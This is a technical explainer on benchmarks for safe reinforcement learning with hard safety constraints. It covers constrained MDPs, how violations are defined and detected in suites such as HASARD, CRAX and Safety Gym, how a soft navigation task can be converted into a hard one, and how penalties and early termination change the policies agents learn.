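# Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Hard Safety Constraints and Termination on Violation

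## Hard constraints, costs and episodes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the program must also avoid situations that its designers have marked as unsafe. Researchers compare methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of simulated tasks, such as steering a small robot past obstacles or playing a video game without harming bystanders. Most of these benchmarks allow some unsafe behaviour in each attempt, but stricter ones allow none and may stop the attempt as soon as something unsafe happens.

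### A robot crossing a room

Suppose a robot has to reach a door across a room where part of the floor is a forbidden zone. The program that controls the robot is the agent. At each time step, the agent observes the robot's position and picks an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A policy may be random, meaning that it gives each action a probability. After every action, the environment returns a reward, which in this example is 10 points for reaching the door and −0.1 for each step. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and the return is the sum of its rewards.

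The robot has two sensible routes. The short one runs along the edge of the zone and takes 30 steps, for a return of 10 − 3 = 7. The detour takes 50 steps, for a return of 5. But the floor near the edge is slippery, and in one crossing out of ten the robot slides into the zone and spends 20 of its 30 steps there. The reward does not depend on time spent in the zone, so an agent that maximises return takes the short route.

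The environment therefore gives a second number at each step, the cost, which is 1 inside the zone and 0 outside it. A step with a cost above zero is a violation. The short route has a total cost of 0 in nine of ten crossings and 20 in the tenth, an average of 2. The detour always has a total cost of 0.

An episode terminates when the environment reaches a certain state, such as the robot arriving at the door. It is truncated when a time limit runs out, say after 100 steps. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a standard software interface for such environments, separates the two because learning algorithms have to treat them differently. No reward can follow a termination, whereas a truncated episode could have continued. Under termination on violation, the first step inside the zone also ends the episode, so the slide has a total cost of 1 instead of 20.

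### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution of starting states, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions and a limit for each, as Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, set out. With a single cost, a policy π has an expected return and an expected total cost:

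$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big],\qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big].$$

Theoretical work often multiplies the term for step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies just below 1, so that later steps count for less. The task is then to maximise the expected return subject to a safety requirement, which may take any of these forms:

$$J_c(\pi)\le d \;\;(d>0) \qquad\text{or}\qquad J_c(\pi)=0 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{P}_\pi\big[\exists\, t:\ c_t>0\big]=0.$$

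A soft constraint requires the expected cost to stay at or below a positive number d, called the cost limit, while a hard constraint requires zero expected cost or zero probability of any violation.

The choice of constraint changes which policy is best. With a cost limit of 5, the robot can take the short route every time, for an average cost of 2 and a return of 7. With a limit of 1, its best policy is to choose between the short route and the detour at random at the start, with equal probability, for an average cost of 1 and an average return of 6. Under a hard constraint, it can only take the detour, for a return of 5. A cost limit therefore permits some risk, and the optimal policy takes that risk when doing so raises the return.

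The chance constraint falls between the soft and hard cases. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formulates it as staying in the safe set over the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. The short route satisfies this constraint for δ = 0.1 but not for δ = 0.05. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) identify seven common formulations and observe that those requiring safety with certainty are usually safer but earn less reward.

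Researchers disagree about which problems call for hard constraints. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) treat battery use and wear as soft constraints, and collisions with people as hard ones. They argue that a positive limit on catastrophic failures confuses the problem statement with an algorithm setting, because no number of catastrophes is acceptable. They also list self-driving cars as a hard case. In *HASARD*, a benchmark built on the video game Doom, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) instead recommend an adjustable limit for driving among unpredictable pedestrians, where perfect safety is unattainable, and give nuclear reactor control as the hard case. The disagreement is partly about whether any policy could meet a hard constraint. If the robot also slipped occasionally on the detour, the hard problem would have no solution, and a benchmark built on it could only measure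 how far each method fell short.

### Why zero on average means never

The two hard requirements allow exactly the same policies, provided that no cost is negative. Let C be the total cost of an episode. If C is never negative and its average is zero, then C is zero with probability one, because no episode can offset one with a positive total. Each step's cost must then be zero too, because non-negative costs can sum to zero only if all of them are zero. Conversely, a policy that never commits a violation has C = 0 in every episode, so its average is zero. The argument also holds with discounting, because every γ^t is positive. It fails if costs can be negative. For example, if each step well clear of the zone had a cost of −1, the robot could offset 20 steps inside the zone with 20 steps well clear of it.

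This is convenient because many existing algorithms work with expected costs, and a researcher can run them on a problem with hard constraints by setting the cost limit to zero. Wagner and colleagues did this with every method they compared against their own.

The match is exact only at zero, and a trained policy usually only gets close to zero. One source of mismatch is the size of the cost. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) requires that no step violate the constraint, and defines the cost as the amount by which a state exceeds the safe boundary. If that amount is a distance in metres, a robot that crosses the line by one millimetre for one step in every episode has an average cost of 0.001 and a violation probability of 100%. The definition in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) avoids this by allowing only costs of 0 and 1. The average cost is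 then the expected number of violations, which is at least as large as the probability of any violation. Wachi and colleagues show this by adding up the probabilities of a violation at each step. For the short route, the probability is 0.1 and the bound is 2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

Discounting also reduces the weight of late violations. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 1,000 adds about 0.00004 to the discounted cost, so a policy could fail late in every episode and still have a discounted cost near zero.

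If costs are 0 or 1 and the first violation ends the episode, the episode's total cost is also 0 or 1, so its average equals the probability of a violation. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) describes catastrophic failure this way, with a cost of 1 at the final state. In such an environment, a cost limit of 0.05 is equivalent to a chance constraint with δ = 0.05, and a limit of 25 excludes no policy.

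### What a low average can hide

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other 10. Its average cost is 10, which is under a limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times that limit.

They found the same pattern in trained policies. In one task of Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used suite of simulated robots, a robot has to reach goals among hazards, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. They ran 100 test episodes for each of three policies trained with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). The average cost was 19, within the limit, but the worst tenth of the episodes averaged 139. That tenth accounted for nearly three quarters of the total cost, and the remaining episodes averaged under 6. A reader who saw only the overall average would wrongly infer that the robot regularly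 brushes against hazards.

Average cost also treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones, as Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) point out in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*. Suppose a second robot clips the corner of the zone for two steps on every crossing. Its average cost is 2, the same as for the robot that slides in for 20 steps one time in ten. Yet the sliding robot crosses cleanly 90% of the time, while the second robot never does. Both would fail a hard constraint, but a benchmark that counts clean episodes distinguishes them.

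### Five methods

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), makes actions that turned out well more likely and clips each update to remove the incentive for large policy changes. It ignores cost, so the robot would take the short route. Tomilin and colleagues use PPO as their unsafe baseline.

PPOCost, in the same benchmark, is PPO with a weighted cost subtracted from the reward, so the better route depends on the weight. At a weight of 0.5, the short route scores 7 − 0.5 × 2 = 6, more than the detour's 5. At a weight of 2, it scores only 3. The preferred route changes at a weight of 1, which the designer of a real task would not know beforehand.

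PPO-Lagrangian, for which later papers cite Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, learns that weight during training. It maximises

$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

and raises the price λ while the measured cost is above the limit, then lowers it when the cost is below. With a limit of zero the measured cost can never be below, so the price can only rise, as Wagner and colleagues point out, and a price that has overshot stays too high. Tetteh and Fleming add that with neural networks the scheme does not guarantee even the average.

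CPO restricts each update to policies that are close to the current one and have an estimated expected cost within the limit. If it finds none, it takes a step aimed only at reducing cost.

Shielding works on single actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) places a separate shield either before the agent, where it lists safe actions, or after it, where it replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. The shield needs at least a rough model of the environment because it has to look ahead, as a car must brake long before it reaches a cliff. The other four methods need no such model, which makes a direct comparison awkward. A shield can also allow some risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds shields with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 for a slippery world with lava, and a threshold of 0 for another environment.

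### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

A method can violate constraints thousands of times during training and still produce a policy that never violates them. Whether the training violations matter depends on where training takes place. Wagner and colleagues consider only the finished policy because they assume training happens in simulation or another setting that contains the damage. Ray and colleagues expected training to move into the real world, where a robot must not injure anyone while it explores, so OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the suite released with their work, was aimed at agents that respect constraints during training.

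Strict safety during training requires knowledge that the agent cannot get by trial and error. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) requires the constraint to hold at every step of every training episode. Its algorithm starts from a known safe policy, because it could not get through even the first episode safely without one. It is also given the states that each action can lead to, since an action that is harmless now may lead to a state from which the agent cannot continue safely.

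Weaker promises often go by similar names. Achiam and colleagues say that CPO guarantees near-satisfaction of the constraints throughout training, while the survey by Wachi and colleagues credits it with no safety guarantee, during training or after. The formula explains some of the gap. After an update, the expected discounted cost is at most

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

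where κ limits the size of the update and ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action before the old one resumes. With γ = 0.99, κ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the second term is about 140. If no step can cost more than 1, the discounted cost of any policy whatever is at most 100. With these values the guarantee rules nothing out.

A "hard" constraint may limit only the expected cost in each episode, not the cost of each trajectory. In *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024), zero hard violation means that the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. Soft violation is the expected cost minus the budget, summed over episodes, so with a budget of 5, a policy with an expected cost of 10 and one with an expected cost of 0 cancel out. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement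 Learning* (2026) uses a similar notion of safety during learning and states that it does not cover each individual trajectory. Under a budget of 5, a robot that takes the short route in every training episode is safe by both papers' definitions, even though it slides into the forbidden zone one time in ten.

Ending episodes at the first violation does not make training safe, since each episode that ends this way contains a violation. A benchmark of training safety counts those episodes. A benchmark of the finished policy runs new episodes with learning stopped and random exploration switched off, as Tetteh and Fleming did. Wagner and colleagues are interested in the deployed policy, but they average rewards and costs over the last 50 episodes of training, when the policy was still choosing actions partly at random.

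## Defining a violation and building the environment

A careless definition of the cost shifts every score a little when the cost limit is 25, but when the limit is zero, a single step that may or may not be a violation turns a clean episode into a failed one. Before training any agent, a designer therefore has to name the unsafe event, write the test that detects it, check that an agent can avoid it from every starting state, check that avoiding it means giving up some reward, and set the difficulty.

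HASARD is a good example for these jobs because Tomilin and colleagues ran all six of its games under both soft and hard constraints. In Volcanic Venture, the agent collects items from platforms surrounded by lava. In Armament Burden, it carries weapons back to a base and should not exceed a weight capacity. In Precipice Plunge, it climbs down a cave, where long falls cause damage. In Remedy Rush, it picks up health items scattered among harmful ones. In Collateral Damage, it fires rockets at distant enemies with neutral bystanders nearby, and in Detonator's Dilemma, it shoots explosive barrels while bystanders wander. An episode lasts at most 2,100 time steps, or one minute of play.

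### Naming the unsafe event

The definition of a violation should be precise enough for two people watching the same recording to agree on whether one occurred. In their overview of the games, Tomilin and colleagues describe the cost in Collateral Damage as harming neutral units, but their cost function counts only the neutral units that the agent eliminates. At the easiest level a bystander has 60 health points, so a rocket that wounds one without killing it adds nothing to the cost. This difference matters more under a hard constraint than a soft one, because it determines whether the episode contains a violation and not just the size of the cost.

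The weights inside a cost function also stop mattering under a hard constraint. In Detonator's Dilemma, the cost at each step is the number of bystanders eliminated plus 0.04 for each health point the agent loses. These weights make sense in a sum, where one dead bystander equals 25 lost health points. But if only zero cost is acceptable, any loss of the agent's health is a violation, just as a bystander's death is, while wounding a bystander still isn't. A designer who wants to forbid only bystander deaths has to remove the agent's health from the cost.

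Volcanic Venture and Precipice Plunge define cost as the health lost since the previous step. In a game with health packs, this formula would produce negative costs when the agent regains health. Those could cancel the positive costs, so the average cost could be zero even if violations occurred.

Costs that measure an amount need a tolerance. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) presents nine planning and scheduling problems from industry. In one, the agent runs the compressors of a gas plant, and part of the cost is proportional to the gap between supply and forecast demand, in either direction. Production rates are continuous, so a policy that adds random noise to its actions will almost never make the gap exactly zero. A hard version of the task would need to set the cost to zero within a band, such as 1% either side of demand, or every method would fail at the first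 step.

### Writing the test

A simulator may advance several time steps between checks for a violation. HASARD repeats each action for four frames, so about 0.11 seconds pass between decisions. If the check compares the agent's health before and after those frames, it catches any damage in between, because lost health does not come back. If it tests only whether the agent is standing on lava at the next decision, it misses an agent that touches the lava in the second frame and is back on a platform by the fourth.

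The same gap exists for robots. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) describes a suite of eight simulated robot tasks that runs on graphics processors. Its four-legged Ant robot receives a new command every 0.05 seconds and runs at about 2.62 metres per second when nothing restrains it, so it covers 13 cm between commands. If it cuts the corner of a forbidden zone along a path with 5 cm inside the zone, and the test checks its position only at each command, the chance of detecting the violation is 5/13, or 38%.

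The average cost is still correct, because the test records an average of 0.38 violations per crossing and the robot spends 0.38 steps inside. But every crossing is a violation, and the test misses 62% of them. A test that is good enough for a soft constraint can therefore be badly wrong for a hard one.

There are several remedies. The environment can run the test at every internal simulator step and remember a positive result until the next command. It can also test the whole line between two successive positions p and p′ against a circular hazard with centre h and radius r, and record a violation if

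$$\min_{0\le s\le 1}\big\|(1-s)\,p+s\,p'-h\big\|<r.$$

If the designer can only test single positions, a slightly larger hazard will do. For a robot that moves in a straight line at speed v between tests spaced Δt apart, the radius

$$r'=\sqrt{r^2+(v\Delta t/2)^2}$$

is large enough that no crossing of the original circle escapes. With a radius of 20 cm and the Ant's 13 cm per command, r′ is 21 cm. The price is that a robot passing within the extra centimetre may fail without having touched the real hazard.

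Checking only some points in space can also miss violations. In CRAX's Reach task, a two-part arm has to touch a target without passing over flat hazards, and the environment detects contact by testing separate points along the arm. A hazard narrower than the spacing between points can lie under the arm undetected. Calculating the distance from the hazard's centre to the nearest part of each arm segment avoids this problem because it covers the whole segment.

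A violation can also happen too late to be recorded. In Collateral Damage, a rocket takes time to cross the map, so if the agent fires just before the time limit, the episode ends before the rocket lands and the bystander's death is not recorded. To catch such deaths, the designer can keep the simulator running, without further actions, until every rocket has landed.

### Checking that a safe policy exists

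From some starting states, no policy can avoid a violation. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes a task called Run, in which the robot starts at a set speed in a random direction. In a task like this, a robot that moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 cm to stop. If it starts 20 cm from a hazard, heading straight for it and unable to swerve in time, it will reach the hazard under any policy.

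If a violation is unavoidable from 5% of starting states, no policy can finish more than 95% of its episodes cleanly. A policy that finishes 94% cleanly has avoided a violation in about 99% of the episodes where that was possible, but a reader who doesn't know about the unavoidable violations sees only that the robot fails about one time in seventeen.

For a small environment, a designer can find every hopeless state by working backwards. The designer starts with the set of unsafe states and keeps adding any state from which every action has some chance of leading into the set, until no more states qualify. Take a corridor with a hazard at cell 5, where a robot can change its speed by at most one cell per step and then moves by its new speed. Cell 4 with speed 2 is in the set because even braking carries the robot into cell 5. Cell 2 with speed 3 is also in the set because braking takes the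 robot to cell 4 with speed 2. A check that looked only one step ahead would accept cell 2 with speed 3 as a starting state, since the robot is three cells from the hazard and can brake safely on its next step, but it can no longer avoid the hazard after that.

In a large simulator, the practical alternative is a scripted controller with access to information that the agent lacks, such as a full map. If the controller finishes from a given start without a violation, that start is solvable, and the designer inspects the rest. A skilled human can also test the starts if told to avoid all violations. Tomilin and colleagues recorded a human player for ten episodes of each HASARD game, but as a comparison for the soft version, which allows cost up to a limit. The player's average cost was 46 at the easiest level of Volcanic Venture and 1.2 at the middle level of Remedy Rush. Those recordings provide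 a target for return but don't show whether a person could play well at zero cost.

Tomilin and colleagues designed the HASARD games so that an agent can always avoid costs. In Precipice Plunge, for example, it can do so by staying on the top step, so requiring only that a violation-free policy exists is a weak requirement. Such a policy must also be able to earn a worthwhile return. Otherwise, doing nothing is the best policy, and the benchmark cannot distinguish an overly cautious method from an impossible task. This matters for HASARD because two of the three methods tested under hard constraints mostly learned to do nothing.

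A short calculation is enough to do this check for Precipice Plunge, where a fall causes damage only beyond 96 units of height. At Level 1 the agent descends a staircase with steps of 24 units, well within that limit. For Levels 2 and 3, Tomilin and colleagues describe rows of pillars 192 units apart in height, with each pillar shifted at random by up to 50 units. The smallest possible drop between rows is then 92 units, and if the shifts are uniform and independent, only about one pair of pillars in 1,250 allows a harmless drop. But their formula for pillar heights permits shifts of up to half the row spacing, or 96 units, which under the same assumptions raises the proportion to one pair in eight. Since each row has several pillars to choose from, a safe descent is plausible under the formula but very unlikely under the description. At Level 3 the pillars also move up and down, so an agent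 could wait for a gap to shrink. Anyone planning to use the upper levels with a hard constraint should first measure the drops in the running game.

Events outside the agent's control need the same attention. In Remedy Rush, new items appear at random places every 120 frames. If a harmful item could appear where the agent is standing, even a motionless agent would sometimes fail. At the higher levels of Volcanic Venture, the platforms change position at intervals, and HASARD briefly makes the agent invulnerable after each change so that it can reach safety. Moving hazards, such as the "gremlins" in Safety Gym, can also force an agent in their path to move.

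### Checking that the constraint conflicts with reward

If the most rewarding behaviour is already safe, every competent method will satisfy the constraint, and the benchmark will not measure safety. The standard check is to train an agent that ignores cost. Ray and colleagues included such agents in their Safety Gym experiments to show that good task performance did not guarantee safety. In Safety-Gymnasium, PPO exceeded the cost limit of 25 in all 46 single-agent tasks that Ji and colleagues list, with average costs from 33 to 960.

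The result of this check depends on the limit. In CRAX, unconstrained PPO stayed below the cost limit of 25 in two of the easiest tasks. Its average cost was 20 in Humanoid Height, where a walking figure has to keep low, and 15 in Walker Pathway, where a two-legged robot has to step around hazards. Tomilin and colleagues point out in the CRAX paper that the constraint has no effect on the trained policy at that limit. The same policy would fail with a limit of zero, so these two tasks might work well for comparing methods under a hard constraint, even though they are useless for that under the soft one.

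Adding a consequence can have the opposite effect, because an agent earns no further reward after a violation that ends the episode. In the earlier example of the robot crossing a room, suppose that entering the forbidden zone ends the episode and that a slide happens at step 5. A crossing with a slide then returns −0.5, and the short route returns 7 − 7.5p on average, where p is the probability of a slide. At p = 0.1, the short route averages 6.25, which is still more than the detour's 5. Once p exceeds about 0.27, the detour has the higher average return, and an agent that maximizes reward alone will choose it.

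Something like this happened in Armament Burden, where the hard rule takes away the agent's weapons when it exceeds the capacity. Tomilin and colleagues found that PPO learned to avoid the heavier weapons without receiving any cost signal. The rule had made overloading unprofitable. A designer should therefore run the unconstrained agent twice, once with violations only recorded and once with their consequence also applied. A large drop in violations in the second run means that ordinary reward-seeking now produces much of the safe behavior that the benchmark was meant to test.

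### Setting difficulty levels

A single difficulty setting soon stops being informative because either every method succeeds or none does. HASARD has three levels for each game. Some changes between levels are numerical. Lava covers 60%, 70% and 80% of the floor in Volcanic Venture, and Remedy Rush has 40, 60 and 80 harmful items. Other changes add new mechanics, such as platforms that relocate at Level 2 and also wobble at Level 3. In CRAX's Goal task, a robot drives to a series of targets. The easiest level has 12 hazards that the robot can pass through, and the hardest adds 8 solid ones.

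Difficulty levels that suit a soft constraint can be much too far apart for a hard one. Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of a violation at each step of a 1,000-step episode, and adding hazards raises this to 0.2% at the second level and 0.5% at the third. The average costs per episode are 1, 2 and 5, all far below a limit of 25. If the steps are independent, the fraction of episodes without a violation is 0.999^1000, or 37%, at the first level, 14% at the second and 0.7% at the third. Doubling the episode length to 2,000 steps at the first level also lowers the fraction to 14%. A designer who reuses levels from a soft benchmark will probably need to move them closer together or shorten the episodes.

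Each level also needs its own check that a safe policy exists. In CRAX's Spider Lift, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping certain feet off the floor: two at Level 1, three at Level 2 and four at Level 3, which leaves two to walk on. At Level 3, the five methods that respected the cost limit earned returns of 0.0 or 0.1, against 15.6 for unconstrained PPO. Perhaps the robot cannot walk on two feet, or perhaps the methods failed to learn how. Their policies barely moved but still had average costs between 1.1 and 1.6, possibly because the robot starts with all six feet on the floor. If so, a hard-constraint version would begin every episode with a violation.

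### Two rules that HASARD calls hard

In the soft version of Volcanic Venture, the agent starts with 1,000 health points and loses one for each step on lava. It can cross three steps of lava to reach an item, incur a cost of 3 and carry on. In the hard version, touching lava removes all the agent's remaining health and ends the episode immediately, so it can't reach the item by the same shortcut.

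Armament Burden has a different rule. Suppose that the capacity is 2 and the agent picks up a weapon that brings its load to 2.5, an excess of 25%. In the soft version, its speed drops by a quarter. The cost is 0.25 at the step of the pickup and a tenth of that, 0.025, at each later step until it sheds the load, so a journey of 100 steps back to base adds 2.5. In the hard version, the agent immediately drops every weapon and incurs a cost of 10, but the episode continues. The agent can then collect weapons and break the rule again, so three breaches give a total cost of 30.

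Tomilin and colleagues use "hard constraint" both for ending the episode on a violation and for imposing a severe penalty within the game. Both rules set the cost limit to zero, but the returns measure different things. Under termination, an episode holds at most one violation, and its return depends on how long the agent survived. Under confiscation, the episode runs its full length, and a policy that commits a violation in every episode can still deliver plenty of weapons between violations. An average over the two games combines survival with productivity after a mistake, so a benchmark should state which rule each task uses.

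The size of the cost also varies. Under the published formula, a first touch of lava has a cost of 1,000, equal to the agent's full health, while a fall in Precipice Plunge appears to have a flat cost of 10. Yet PPO's average cost in hard Volcanic Venture was 1,410, which is inconsistent with the formula. Under a hard rule, it is safest to set the cost of a violation to 1. The definition should also state whether the agent keeps the reward it earned before the violation. Tomilin and colleagues write that termination withholds all rewards, but they report positive reward for PPO in games that end this way.

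### What other suites do at a violation

Safety Gym lets an episode continue after a violation. In the experiments by Ray and colleagues, every episode ran for 1,000 steps however often the robot drove through a hazard, and each unsafe step had a cost of 1. The suite reports a separate cost for each kind of hazard and a combined cost, and users set the cost limit. Ji and colleagues kept and extended some of these tasks in Safety-Gymnasium. PPO's average costs there are in the hundreds, which can happen only if episodes continue long after the first violation.

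*AI Safety Gridworlds* is a set of small two-dimensional puzzles from DeepMind. As Ray and colleagues describe it, the agent receives an ordinary reward, while a performance function hidden from the agent measures whether it reached its goal safely. This suits research on agents with flawed instructions, but an agent that learns only from reward has no signal from which to learn a constraint. Only one of the puzzles is about safe exploration.

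Safe-control-gym, a suite of control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart or flying a quadrotor, leaves more to its users. According to Ji and colleagues, users specify the constraints in a configuration and can add disturbances to the robot's inputs, state and mass properties. Two papers can therefore define a violation differently for the same task, so each needs to report its configuration with its results.

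SafeOR-Gym often prevents the unsafe event and assigns a cost to the attempt. In its power-station task, each generator has to stay on or off for a minimum time. If the agent tries to switch one too early, the environment repairs the action to respect the limit and adds a cost. The violation is therefore the forbidden request, since the simulated generator never breaks the rule. The repair works like the shields described earlier, except that it applies to every agent. To build a version where a violation ends the episode, the designer would have to decide whether the real power station would make the same repair. If it would, ending the episode punishes the agent for a harmless request. If only the simulator makes the repair, it hides the damage that the request would do in reality. At least one task, which schedules batteries on an electricity grid, never ends an episode early.

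### When a robot falls over

Episodes in CRAX can end early, but usually for a reason unrelated to the safety constraints. If a robot can lose its balance, the episode ends when its torso leaves a set height range or tilts too far. The Ant's torso, for example, has to stay between 0.2 and 1.0 metres. This is a long-standing convention in simulated walking tasks, and it avoids simulating a robot that has already fallen. The two-part arm in the Reach task cannot fall, so its episodes never end early, although touching a hazard incurs a cost.

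Suppose a walking robot runs 100 episodes. In 20 it falls on clear ground, which ends the episode, in 30 it steps in a hazard but walks on to the time limit, and in 50 it does neither. Counting early endings as violations would give 20. The correct count is 30 if only stepping in a hazard is a violation, or 50 if the designer also considers a fall unsafe.

The choice affects what agents learn. If entering a hazard counts as a violation but falling does not, a robot that falls at its first step records no violations. CRAX's Pathway task addresses this by charging a cost for falling as well as for stepping in hazards. But it adds the two together, so an average cost of 6 does not show whether the robot fell or stepped in a hazard. Recording falls, constraint violations and time limits separately would avoid this ambiguity, much as Safety Gym reports each kind of cost separately.

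### Converting a soft navigation task into a hard one

PointGoal1 in Safety Gym is a convenient starting point. A small robot drives to a goal, a new goal appears elsewhere, and this repeats for 1,000 steps. The floor has circular hazards and one fragile vase, which carries no cost. The designer could make a hard-constraint version of this task with the following changes.

| Setting | Soft version | Hard version |
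|---|---|---|
| Unsafe event | Robot enters a hazard | Robot's centre crosses a hazard's edge, however briefly |
| Vase | Present, no cost | Removed, so that every hazard in the scene counts |
| Detection | One cost reading per step | Test at every internal simulator step, with the result kept until the next action |
| Cost | 1 for each step in a hazard | 1 at the first violation, so at most 1 per episode |
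| Cost limit | 25 | 0 |
| End of episode | Always at step 1,000 | Termination at the first violation, otherwise truncation at step 1,000 |
| Reward at the violating step | Paid as usual | None; the agent keeps earlier rewards |
| Terminal penalty | None | None at first; a separate decision |
| Start | Random layout | Robot at rest; new layout drawn if it is too close to a hazard or has no clear path to the goal |
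| Later goals | Random position | New position drawn if a hazard covers the goal or blocks every path |
| Difficulty | Number of hazards chosen by average cost | Number of hazards chosen by the fraction of clean episodes |
| Records | Return and total cost | Also the reason for ending and the step of the violation |

The robot, its sensors and the reward for approaching the goal stay the same. Keeping that reward preserves the conflict between safety and reward, because it encourages the robot to head straight for the goal even when a hazard lies in the way.

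A policy can satisfy the soft constraint and still violate the hard one in most episodes. Suppose a policy exactly meets the soft limit, with an average cost of 25, and each visit to a hazard lasts 10 steps. It then makes an average of 2.5 visits per 1,000-step episode. If the visits come at random and at a steady rate, the chance of an episode with none is e^−2.5, or 8%, so the other 92% of episodes would end in a violation. If each visit lasted 25 steps, the policy would average one visit per episode, and 37% of episodes would have no violation. Unconstrained PPO had an average cost of 48 in the Safety-Gymnasium version of this task. With 10-step visits, it would finish fewer than one episode in 100 without a violation.

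Four short trials will expose most mistakes in the conversion:

- A robot that never moves should finish every episode cleanly. If it fails, the environment is producing violations by itself.
- A scripted driver with a full map should reach goals without a violation. Its failures point to impossible layouts.
- A robot that drives across the edges of hazards at top speed should fail every time, or the test has gaps.
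- PPO trained without any cost signal should fail often, or the hazards are not in the way of the reward.

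## Setting the consequences of a violation

The hard version of PointGoal1 ends an episode at the first violation but does not specify the terminal penalty. The penalty matters because an agent that learns only from reward learns about a constraint from how a violation changes its return. Ending the episode, subtracting points and taking away reward already earned change the return by different amounts, so they can produce different policies even though the cost limit is zero in every case.

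### What a violation takes away

Suppose a robot earns points by collecting items. When it enters a forbidden zone, it has 500 points and can expect 300 more before the time limit.

| Rule | What the robot loses | Average loss here |
|---|---|---|
| Termination alone | Future reward | 300 |
| Termination with a penalty of 100 | Future reward and the penalty | 400 |
| Loss of all reward earned | Future and past reward | 800 |
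| Termination with probability 0.25 | Future reward, one time in four | 75 |

Termination alone deters violations less as the time limit approaches. On the last step, a robot that can gain 10 points at a 5% risk of a violation gains 9.5 on average by trying. A penalty of 100 points reduces this to 4.5, so the robot still does better to try. If a violation instead wipes out the 500 points, trying loses 15.5 on average, and the robot does better not to try.

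When a violation wipes out earlier reward, the best action depends on the running total, so the agent has to observe that total to learn when to be careful. A robot with only 50 points should take the gamble, since its expected gain is 9.5 − 2.5 = 7, although it faces the same hazard from the same place as a robot with more points. The rule also cancels earlier losses. In the room-crossing example, a robot that slides into the zone at step 5 has a return of −0.5, which the rule raises to zero. A benchmark can leave training unchanged by applying the rule only when it scores finished policies.

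### The early-terminated MDP

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, turn a constrained problem into an ordinary one by ending the episode when the agent breaks the constraint. They start from a CMDP with a horizon of H steps, a transition function T, a reward r, a cost c and a cost limit d. To this they add an absorbing state s_e, which no action can leave, and a running total of the cost, b_t = c_1 + … + c_t. The next state and the reward become

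$$(s_{t+1},\,r'_t)=\begin{cases}\big(T(s_t,a_t),\;r(s_t,a_t)\big) & \text{if } b_t\le d,\\[2pt] (s_e,\;r_e) & \text{if } b_t>d,\end{cases}$$

where r_e is the terminal reward, usually a negative number. Read literally, the formula pays r_e again at every later step. In the proof and the algorithm, however, the agent receives it once, and the algorithm then stops the episode. Under a hard constraint d is zero, so the first violation ends the episode and the agent does not need to know b_t.

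Their main proposition is that if r_e is low enough, the best policy in the early-terminated MDP is also the best policy in the original constrained problem. The proof compares returns. A policy that stays within the limit never reaches s_e, so its trajectory and its return are the same in both problems. A policy that breaks the limit at step h collects h rewards and then r_e. The best achievable return is therefore

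$$V^*_{ET}=\max\Big\{\max_{\pi\ \text{safe}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t,\;\; \max_{\pi\ \text{unsafe}}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{h_\pi} r_t+r_e\Big)\Big\}.$$

The h rewards have a finite maximum, so lowering r_e eventually gives every unsafe policy a lower return than the best safe one. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a horizon of 1,000 steps, any r_e below −1,000 is low enough if a safe policy exists.

The proof assumes deterministic dynamics, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. From a given start, each policy in the proof therefore either always violates the constraint or never does, so the proof doesn't cover a robot that slips one time in ten.

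Sun and colleagues also argue that early termination saves training data. They measure regret, the reward an algorithm loses during training compared with the optimal policy. If S is the set of states and the agent can never leave the unsafe subset S_c once it enters, the worst-case regret without termination is at least |S| / (|S| − |S_c| + 1) times the worst-case regret with it. In a grid of 256 cells with 100 cells of lava, that ratio is 256/157, or about 1.6. Termination saves data because the agent does not have to learn what to do inside the lava.

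### When ending early pays

Sun and colleagues tested their method in a maze where the agent receives −0.1 per step until it reaches the goal and an episode lasts 32 steps. If stepping into lava ended the episode with no penalty, an agent that did so at step 5 would score −0.5, while one that stood still for all 32 steps would score −3.2. Until the agent has found the goal, entering the lava as quickly as possible would therefore appear to give the highest score.

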